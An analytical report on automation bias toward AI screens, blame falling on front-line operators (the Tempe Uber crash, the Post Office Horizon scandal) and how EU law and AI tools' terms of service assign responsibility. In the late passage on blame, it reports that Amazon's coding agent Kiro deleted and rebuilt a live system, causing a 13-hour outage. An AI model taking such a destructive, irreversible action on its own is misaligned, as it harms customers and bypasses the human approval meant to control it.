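Supporting evidence can make bad advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer skin-disease questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing an AI assistant's answer and its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctors who judged that none of the sources supported the assistant kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept their correct answer in only eight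 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so some of the gap may come from harder questions.

Counting every mistake that a person shares with a machine can overstate automation bias, because the person might have made some of those mistakes alone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the pathologists' diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them. In 81 of the 93, the unaided diagnosis had also been wrong, so the AI had turned a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times. Similarly, the employee might have published the plug-in without any rating, because the code was hard to read or because she had 60 others to get through.

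The newest large study of code review, Newman's survey, relies on developers' self-reports. After relying on AI, 46% of respondents worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, yet 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews. These answers are compatible because a tool can find many small problems and still encourage people to overlook a large one, as in Tufano's experiment. AI does not always save time, either. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer on average to close.

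The evidence on professional content moderators is thinner. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators relied so heavily on algorithmic suggestions that their judgements became very similar to the AI's. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) instead analysed how 450 ordinary users in Germany reported illegal posts through a copy of a social media reporting form. One group saw a single AI suggestion for which law the post broke, with a short reason. They chose the right law 87% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions misled people most when they were close to the truth, which is discouraging for anyone who checks submissions designed to look innocent.

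### Twenty missed or forty

None of these experiments measured people deciding whether to install an approved plug-in, so the catch rates here are invented. The marketplace's screen approves 50 of the 1,000 harmful plug-ins. Suppose relying users would catch 60% of harmful plug-ins that had no approval badge before they did any damage, perhaps by reading complaints online or asking someone who knows about software, but only 20% of those with one. Of the 50 approved, users would miss 20 if the company screened plug-ins without telling them, and 40 if it displayed the badge.

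The badge has doubled the number of harmful plug-ins that nobody stops, although the screen is as accurate as before. An operator that tests only its screen would miss the additional 20, because they result from how it presents the verdict and don't appear in the screen's error rate.

Even so, users are much better off than they would be without the screen, when they would face all 1,000 harmful plug-ins and miss 400. With the screen and its badge, they miss 40. This is a tenfold improvement, but only half of what the operator might have promised by assuming that users would stay as careful as before.

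A screen that misses more could leave users worse off than no screen. Let m be the share of harmful submissions that the screen approves, c the share that users catch unaided, and d the share of approved harmful submissions that they catch. The screen with its badge reduces undetected harm only if m(1 − d) is less than 1 − c. With the figures above, m must be below 0.5. On PyPI, Montaruli and colleagues' detector missed 57% of malicious releases at the strictest limit on false alarms they tested. If PyPI put a badge on everything that passed at that setting, and its users relaxed their checking as much as the marketplace's users did, about 46% of malicious releases would go undetected, compared with 40% without a screen.

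The calculation assumes that users are as good at spotting the 50 plug-ins that got past the screen as they are at spotting the other 950. They may not be, because a disguise that works on a model can work on a person too. If users would have caught only 30% of these 50 without the badge, the badge adds only 15 undetected plug-ins even if users stop checking altogether.

Relying on the badge can be sensible. If a proper check takes ten minutes, having one user check each of the 97,020 harmless approved plug-ins would take about 16,000 hours and find no harm. That is about 800 hours for each of the 20 extra harmful plug-ins such checks might catch. A busy bookkeeper could reasonably decide that her ten minutes are better spent on other work. The patients might disagree, because their records are at risk and skipping the check saves them no time.

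### Which remedies work

Warnings and training are the cheapest remedies and the least effective. The doctors in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course that covered, among other things, how to evaluate AI output critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. In the experiments with two-person crews, Skitka and her colleagues found that training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. A warning can remind people to weigh contrary evidence they have already seen, but it is less useful to an employee who never opened the file.

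Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites research in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. An explanation gives reasons for the verdict it accompanies, so a fluent one may make a wrong verdict more convincing.

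Another group in Sekwenz's experiment saw arguments for and against several possible laws, with none selected in advance. When the AI was wrong, 74% of this group chose correctly, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion and a reason. When the AI was right, the figures were 82% and 87%, though that difference could be chance. The group that saw both sides also had a median time about half a minute longer than the other group's, which was nearly three and a half minutes. The marketplace could copy this format by showing the employee the strongest grounds for suspicion about each plug-in, such as the fact that it reads files outside its own folder, before she decides. Sekwenz and colleagues tested wrong suggestions, so it is uncertain how well the format would work when the screen has flagged nothing suspicious.

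There is less evidence for forced delay. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people wait for AI advice, ask for it, or commit to an answer before seeing it. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A pause also helps only if people think during it. If the employee sees "safe" first and then has to wait 30 seconds before the publish button works, she may well spend the time on something else. Hiding the rating until she has recorded her own view makes more sense, but then she has to review every plug-in properly, and the company bought the screen to avoid that work.

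Seeded test cases make harmful items less rare for reviewers. The operator plants known harmful items among the real ones and tells reviewers afterwards whether they caught them. Airport X-ray systems similarly insert images of fake weapons. Wolfe and his colleagues reported in 2007 that several other attempts to correct the low-prevalence effect failed. Short retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback did work, and volunteers stayed alert afterwards when targets became rare again. If an employee reviews 20 real approvals a day, one planted plug-in a day would give her something to find in every 21. It would also show the company how often she catches harmful plug-ins, which it otherwise has almost no way of knowing. The tests would take some of her time and cause some extra false alarms, because people who expect to find something report more.

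Accountability can help too. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made students answerable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and both kinds of accountability reduced automation bias. This supports holding people responsible for outcomes, but only if, like the students, they know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves and have accurate information to check against. The employee might respond similarly if her manager asked about mistakes and gave her time to avoid them. If the manager counts only plug-ins published per day, she has reason to check less. The bookkeeper has no comparable way to check plug-ins, and a clause requiring her to verify them does not give her one.

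The developers in Newman's survey reported useful strategies for the other main problems with AI review tools, such as inaccurate or long-winded comments, but none for over-reliance.

### When people trust AI too little

People can also ignore a machine that is right. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without access to a language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had no access, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes as sobering for advocates of human–AI collaboration.

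Chanda's figures show the same problem in a milder form. By the study's counts, the assistant was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so copying its every answer would have been more accurate than the 82.6% the doctors achieved using their own judgement. When the doctors were wrong and the assistant was right, they failed to adopt its answer more than a third of the time. Urging everyone to be more sceptical of AI could make such mistakes more common.

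People who see many false alarms learn to ignore warnings, including the correct ones. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of an AI review tool were "super noisy and so people are going to ignore it". The marketplace's screen has this problem because two-thirds of its rejections are mistaken. An employee who regularly releases harmless plug-ins that the screen blocked may come to distrust its rejections and trust its approvals, and either habit can let something harmful through.

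Whether a person and an AI do better together than either does alone depends on which is better at the task and how they share it. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, but it tended to beat both when the person was the stronger partner. In most such experiments, the person can overrule the AI in either direction. Reviewers who can only reject what the screen has approved, such as the marketplace's users, cannot add to its false approvals, however inattentive they are. The screen alone lets through 50 harmful plug-ins and the users alone would miss 400, but together they miss 40, even when the users are least careful.

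### Lapses that anyone would make

A mistake that only one reviewer in 20 makes is a reason to look closely at that reviewer, but when most competent people make it under the same conditions, the conditions probably explain more of it than her character does. Very experienced radiologists got more than half of their cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and doctors with 20 hours of AI training still made worse diagnoses after bad AI advice. If the marketplace dismisses the employee and gives her replacement the same queue, rating and publish button, it should expect about the same results.

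The employee may still deserve some blame. In Sekwenz's experiment, 46% of people resisted a wrong suggestion even in the format that misled people most. A reviewer who had an hour for each plug-in and never opened a file would have little excuse. But the company decided how many plug-ins she had to review, whether she saw the rating first, and whether anyone measured what she missed. If it had planted test cases, it would know whether she misses more harmful plug-ins than her colleagues or about as many.

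## How blame settles on the nearest person

The only human name that the marketplace's log links to the plug-in that stole the passwords is the employee's, because she clicked the publish button. The entry omits the managers who loosened the screen, the people who designed her page and the people who trained the model. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

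### Control, visibility and blame

Elish's argument starts with how control is divided in complex systems. Designers decide what the machine does and what its operator can see, managers decide on staffing and maintenance, and regulators decide what to tolerate. The operator's choices also matter, but only within limits that others have set.

Her next premise is that one person nevertheless appears to be in charge. Sometimes a rule makes this official, as when US aviation regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the final authority over it. That wording has stayed the same for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying.

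Elish argues that after a failure, people blame whoever they can see. Early news coverage relies on statements from companies and officials, and "human error" in those statements usually means the operator's mistake, not a designer's. She concludes that operators get more blame than their control over the outcome warrants, though she doesn't claim that they are innocent.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a reactor partly melted down after a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. But they had no gauge that directly showed the cooling water level, and the pipe where the trouble began had been clogging for weeks while managers kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

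Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and a junior pilot had pulled the nose up into a stall. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. A typical CNN report led with the pilots' mistakes and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had begun replacing that type of sensor but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified time to take over, so Elish argues that only the human could have failed by that standard.

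Two accidents cannot show how common this pattern is, and Elish describes a case that went the other way. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. When a technician typed commands quickly, the screen could show that the patient had received no dose when they had, so the technician gave another. A New York Times headline attributed the harm to a "Computer Mistake". Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. First, the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Second, the technicians could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients who felt pain.

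### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although its test cars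 had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had designed it to then wait a second before braking, in case the alarm was false and to let the human take over. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because its radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

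Other decisions by Uber weakened the human check. About five months before the crash, the company cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely watched the recordings. Vasquez spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time to avoid the crash. Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on a second phone.

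Officials began to blame the backup driver within days of the crash. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The NTSB published its first findings on the software two months later. A year after the crash, Sheila Polk (2019), the attorney for another Arizona county, decided that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her one-page letter gave no reasons. Polk had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, and she sent it back to that office to consider other charges.

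Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Uber faced no criminal charge. It had quickly paid a settlement to Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

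The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, calls this ranking highly surprising because the board accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describing the crash as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. The board does not assign legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil damages cases, so its ranking mattered mostly for public opinion.

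Vasquez had a clear duty and enough time to carry it out, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber's later changes, none of which she could have made herself, show how much the company had controlled. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention live and left Volvo's braking on. It had also changed its own software to brake in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact.

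### The Post Office and Horizon

The closest precedent for the marketplace's terms of service comes from the UK Post Office, which began installing Fujitsu's Horizon software in its branches in 1999. Horizon was conventional accounting software, not AI. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing from a branch when it wasn't.

The older standard contract made subpostmasters responsible for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally treated a shortfall on Horizon as a debt the subpostmaster had to repay. At the end of each accounting period, subpostmasters had to accept Horizon's figures to keep trading, and the software gave them no way to record a dispute. They also lacked the data to find out what had gone wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless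 someone produced evidence that it was not, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of subpostmasters of stealing between 1999 and 2015, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. It also supported a government department that separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefits fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Some subpostmasters went to prison, and others went bankrupt or lost their homes. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) reports at least seven suicides. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions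 by statute in 2024. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still urging ministers to clear the outstanding compensation claims by the end of the year.

Horizon produced false accusations rather than the false approvals by AI gatekeepers that this report discusses. It is also a more extreme case than Elish's, because many subpostmasters had made no mistake. They were blamed largely because their contract already made them responsible and the accounts were in their names; news coverage had little to do with it.

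The blame stayed on them for so long partly because the organisation that accused them also controlled the records. A developer or an employee who disputes the marketplace's account of a false approval would have a similar problem, because only the company has the records that would show why the screen approved the plug-in.

### Employee, developer and bookkeeper

Whether the employee is a moral crumple zone depends on what she could realistically have done. The company set her workload and designed her page, so her position is close to the one Elish describes. But unlike the Therac-25 technicians, who had almost no way of noticing the error, she could have opened the file. That makes her easier to blame and partly justifies blaming her.

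A developer who deliberately hides password-stealing code in a plug-in deserves the blame, because he controlled the code, knew what it did and deceived everyone else. But he may have used a false name or live in a country that will not extradite him. If nobody can find or extradite him, blame falls on people who are easier to identify but had far less to do with the harm.

The honest developer who used a free component that criminals had tampered with is a mixed case. She chose the component and put her name on the finished plug-in, so she had more control than the bookkeeper. But she may have been no more likely than the screen to find the tampering, and the company examined the same code with better tools before closing her account.

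The bookkeeper had no influence on the screening. She could only decide whether to install the plug-in, and the company's "Checked for safety" badge gave her a reason to install it. Her employer can see from her computer that she installed it, but he doesn't know the managers who loosened the screening. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. The bookkeeper might read that users are responsible for what they install and never ask the company what its badge meant.

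### How people divide blame in experiments

Elish's claim that blame follows visibility rests on news coverage of particular accidents, but psychologists have tested parts of it under controlled conditions. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility. For a machine, the researchers combined the ratings of the car and the company behind it.

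When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. But when the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, they blamed humans more than machines, by about 17 points in the first study of 786 participants. A machine driver received an average blame score of 68 when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human who made the same mistake. A second study gave similar results. Participants had rated the humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of machines don't explain the gap. The gap disappeared in a third study, where drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five.

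A false approval that reaches an employee resembles the case in which both drivers fail, because the AI screen and the employee both miss the harm. If people judge marketplaces as they judge cars, adding a human reviewer reduces the blame on the company even when the reviewer catches nothing. Applying judgments about fictional car crashes to software is a considerable leap, however, and real juries can blame a manufacturer alongside an inattentive driver, as one in Florida did in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

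Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when an AI system had found the bleed, compared with 56% when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% did, but the difference from the no-AI group could be due to chance.

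The marketplace employee agreed with a screen that was wrong, so she is in the same position as the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. Bernstein's results suggest that jurors would judge her about as harshly as if there had been no screen. They would probably judge her much more harshly if the screen had rated the plug-in suspicious and she had published it anyway. This gives her a reason to agree with the screen whatever its rating, because a mistake is safer for her if the screen made it too. Bernstein's experiment doesn't contradict Awad's, because the jurors judged only the radiologist and could not blame the hospital or the AI company.

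The process and the evidence also affect these judgements. In the earlier experiment, jurors who learned the AI's error rates were less likely to hold the radiologist liable, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The marketplace could publish such rates, but they would also show how often its own screen fails. In a 2026 follow-up, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether this second reading reduces liability when the AI misses the problem, as happens in a false approval.

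An AI's involvement can also reduce the blame placed on a person. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (2020), Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung had pairs of people communicate through a messaging app that offered some of them AI-written replies. When a conversation went badly and the AI had been involved, participants assigned some of the responsibility to it and less to their partner. The stakes were much lower than in a data theft, and nobody had to pay for anything. Patients who blamed the screen for the theft of their records would still need to find a person or company to compensate them.

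### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Some philosophers see a different problem, a responsibility gap. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know how it will behave and can control it. Machines that learn can come to behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict. He concluded that when such a machine does harm, there may be no one it would be fair to hold responsible.

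Matthias is concerned with harms for which no one can fairly be blamed, and Elish with harms for which the wrong person is blamed. The same event can involve both problems. Nobody at the marketplace knew that this plug-in stole passwords, so on Matthias's view there may be no one at the company to blame for approving it. Customers and journalists still want someone to blame, and the employee is easy to identify. Elish uses the moral crumple zone to describe how operators come to absorb responsibility when responsibility gaps like this one appear, not to explain why the gaps appear.

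One reply to Matthias is that designers and deployers are responsible for choosing the arrangement. Medsker and Virmani argue in *The accountability vacuum* (2026) that what looks like a machine's own decision comes from objectives, permissions and limits that people chose. The marketplace company could not have predicted that this plug-in would get through, but it could be practically certain that some harmful ones would. It knew this, or should have known it, when it chose the threshold and the badge.

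The reply works well against an operator that ignored its error rate. It is weaker against one that set a sensible threshold, measured its misses and described its checks honestly, because taking a reasonable risk is not a fault, even when it leads to harm. Some of such a company's false approvals may not be the fault of anyone who works there. The resulting gap in accountability is smaller than it seems, because most harmful plug-ins come from someone who meant harm, and a legislature can make a company pay for a loss without deciding that it deserves blame.

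Amazon's account of an outage in December 2025 shows how blame can depend on which decisions an investigator considers. To fix a defect in a cloud-computing service, Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, deleted the live system and rebuilt it, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed this to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani see the engineer as a moral crumple zone, since the agent acted before anyone could step in. That is a good defence of the engineer's conduct during the deletion, but someone had granted the permissions earlier, and nobody had extended Amazon's two-person approval rule to the agent's actions. Whether the engineer deserves blame depends on who made those two decisions.

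### Laws that require a human overseer

Legislators often respond to automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

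Neither duty applies yet. An amending regulation known as the AI omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU passed these changes separately from a larger package so they would take effect before the original August deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

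Even after those dates, the duties probably won't cover the marketplace. The high-risk uses described in the European Commission's *AI Act* include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan, but not checking software for a shop. The articles still matter here because they are the most detailed attempt to say what a human overseer needs. They also cover other kinds of gatekeeper, such as a system that decides which job applicants a recruiter sees.

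In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies and criticized the whole approach. He found that the policies rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they mostly can't, such as spotting which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong. He argued that the policies also make flawed systems look safe enough to use and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to front-line staff. He proposed that before an agency starts using an algorithm, it should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works.

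Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price made a related criticism in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). A law may put a person into a process to correct errors, to treat people with dignity, to slow things down or simply to be liable, and each purpose requires a different job. If lawmakers don't specify the purpose, the person may be held liable without having the means to prevent mistakes. Medsker and Virmani warn that a required review step can give a company "both a legal defense and a moral crumple zone".

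Part of this criticism applies to the AI Act. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the experiments on training and warnings give little reason to think awareness prevents much of it. An employer could also comply on paper by training staff and giving them a reject button, while setting a quota that leaves them no time to use it.

There is still a good case for keeping the duties. A reviewer who catches only some of what a screen misses still prevents harm, and an attentive person in the Tempe car would probably have saved Herzberg's life. People also need to be able to complain to someone who can reverse a decision, and a fully automated screen doesn't offer that. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) proposes naming the decisions that someone must be able to explain, defend and correct. For the marketplace, that could mean that the employee records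 what she examined in each doubtful plug-in and a named manager is accountable for the threshold.

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 also fall on the provider and the deployer, not the overseer, which partly addresses the worry about scapegoats. The maximum fine for breaching them is €15 million or, for a larger company, 3% of worldwide turnover. Suppose a recruitment firm gives an employee 20 seconds to check each rejection by its AI screen, and she misses an obvious error. Once the rules apply, the firm would struggle to argue that she had the support Article 26 requires. A regulator could penalise the firm without deciding whether she was careless, though the Act would not stop the firm from dismissing her.

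## What the terms of service demand of users

The AI Act assigns oversight duties to the companies that build and use an AI system, but those companies' terms of service assign most of these duties to users. The invented marketplace does this in one sentence, while real terms use several clauses, each shifting a different part of the loss to users.

The terms for Cursor, the coding tool with the approving agent, contain nearly all of these clauses. Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), but its terms use the older name.

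### Clause by clause

Cursor's *Terms of Service* make users "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with," the suggestions it generates. Because users have a duty to verify suggestions, a provider can answer a complaint about a bad one by asking why the user relied on it. JetBrains, another maker of programming tools, also requires users to confirm that its AI's output is accurate and suits their situation. If the marketplace had such a clause, the honest developer would have to check the free component she used, which is difficult but within her professional skills, and the bookkeeper would have to check code she cannot read.

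The second half is an assumption of risk, which applies even to users who did verify. A developer who tests her plug-in for a week and still misses the tampering has met the duty to verify, but she bears the loss anyway. Cursor added this wording in June 2025, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025). Its terms are stricter for a feature that runs generated code without manual review. A user who turns it on is "solely responsible for any impact" and must arrange the safeguards, testing and monitoring.

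An "as is" disclaimer removes promises rather than adding duties. In many places, the law reads unwritten promises into a sale, such as that the product is of ordinary quality. Cursor disclaims those promises and does not guarantee that its service is free of errors or viruses. Its terms also leave users to choose whether to install other companies' extensions and plug-ins, and make no promises about them. The bookkeeper's situation is similar, and under such a clause she could hardly argue that offering the plug-in implied it was safe. She could still point to the badge, which is an explicit statement, and a court would have to decide whether a general disclaimer cancels it. For the developer, the disclaimer means she has no guarantee that her component was clean just because it passed the screen.

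Operators also tend to reserve a right to screen without accepting a duty to do so. Cursor "may delete or disable content" that it believes breaks its terms. Google's Chrome Web Store developer agreement has long allowed Google to review and test extensions at any time without obliging it to monitor them. A developer can therefore lose her listing whenever the operator decides to review it. A user who installed something harmful has no contractual claim that the operator failed to review it, even if the listing carried a badge indicating that it had been reviewed.

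Cursor's terms cap what a customer can recover at the fees paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is more. Suppose the dental practice pays the marketplace $20 a month and spends $60,000 on notifying patients and securing its systems. Under the same cap, it could recover at most $120, or 0.2% of its costs. It might get less, because the terms also exclude indirect losses. Cursor's customers also agree not to bring group lawsuits, and few people would sue alone for $120. But the cap applies only to what the company owes its customer, so it does not limit what the patients could claim.

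An indemnity clause requires users to cover some of the company's legal losses. Cursor's applies to claims arising from misuse of the service, a breach of the terms or the law, or user input that violates someone else's rights. If patients won damages from a marketplace with this clause, it could demand that the developer cover those damages and the marketplace's legal fees. An honest developer might owe far more than her plug-in ever earned. A thief who had registered under a false name would probably pay nothing because he would be hard to find.

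Large customers can avoid some of these demands, because a master services agreement with Cursor replaces the standard terms. A dental practice with one bookkeeper is unlikely to get such an agreement.

### How widely providers use these clauses

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared fourteen policy documents for nine AI coding tools. The providers generally gave users the rights to the tools' output and consistently made them responsible for ensuring it was correct and lawful. Indemnity clauses varied more. Replit's requires customers to cover any loss the company suffers from their use of its platform. If the marketplace's terms used that wording, the dental practice might have to reimburse the marketplace for the patients' lawsuit, even though the same theft had harmed the practice.

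OpenAI offers to indemnify some business customers against claims over its models' output, but excludes customers who "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filtering or safety features. An operator that licenses its model from another company is itself a user under that company's terms. If the marketplace had such protection from its supplier, its managers may have forfeited it when they loosened the screen in the spring.

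Treude argues that these terms treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's own intent. That is reasonable when the tool completes a line of code and the programmer reads it, but less so when an agent plans and carries out a long series of changes with little supervision. He also found that products rarely remind users of these obligations, so a developer may see them only once, when she opens an account. His study covers the wording of the terms and does not examine how a court would apply them.

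Terms of service do not always place the duty to verify on the customers best able to perform it. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms require individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it. The three documents they searched that cover customers with volume licences contain no such requirement. They point out that the law may impose a similar duty on those customers anyway.

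Consumer chatbots have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as they stood in November 2025. Pairs of readers coded the terms separately. All six services made users solely responsible for both what they typed and what the model produced. All six providers used automated filters without explaining how they worked, and could suspend or close an account over a violation.

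Pandit and colleagues object that users cannot carry out this responsibility. Users cannot see the filter, so they do not know what it will treat as a violation. The output depends on the provider's model and hidden instructions as well as on the request, and if the output breaks a rule, the user can only reword the request without knowing whether that will work. Most of the providers also prohibited reverse engineering, and Cursor's terms forbid users to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" the service. A marketplace developer who uploaded a harmless imitation of a virus to test whether the screen would catch it might break such a rule.

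The objection works well against penalties, since it is unfair to close someone's account over a rule she had no means of knowing. It is a weaker reason to release submitters from responsibility. The developer can know that her plug-in must not steal passwords without knowing what the screen catches, and publishing the details would help thieves get past the screen. The bookkeeper's ignorance matters more, because she has to decide how much checking to do herself and can't do that sensibly without knowing what the screen tends to miss. The marketplace could tell her this without revealing how the screen works, for example by publishing how often it misses password theft.

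### Contracts compared with product manuals

Treude and Pandit's group read only contracts. Farrag and Saber compared contracts with the documentation of the products they govern, to see whether the two agree on who should check what. They archived 121 documents, 107 of them distinct, including documentation for four coding tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) and eighteen policy documents from seven providers.

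They followed a code change through nine events: assigning the task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening a pull request, running automated checks, review, approval, merging and deployment. At each event they looked for five things, which they call dimensions of accountability:

- **Authority:** who may act.
- **Execution:** who acted, and under whose name.
- **Verification:** who has to check, and whether anything stops the work until they do.
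- **Consequence:** whether the terms hold the provider or the user responsible.
- **Record:** what evidence the event leaves behind.

The manuals covered most of the nine events in some detail, but the contracts named none of them in the sense that programmers use. Where the word "approval" appeared, it meant something else, such as written consent to transfer the agreement. A customer can therefore learn from the terms that she is responsible for the output, but not whether she is supposed to check it at review, at merging or at some other point.

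A second coder, who did not know the first coder's answers, repeated 25 of the decisions about verification and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.81 on whether a mechanism stops the work (confidence interval 0.44 to 1) and 0.75 on who performs the check (0.28 to 1). These are good scores, but the sample was very small. Both disagreements concerned the same rule, which the second coder couldn't find in the archive because the page had failed to download.

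Claims that something was missing from the documentation held up much less well, and later readers refuted five of the eight. The main finding is also a claim of this kind, which is a reason for caution, although a further reading of the tools' documentation did not overturn that finding.

### The Cursor case

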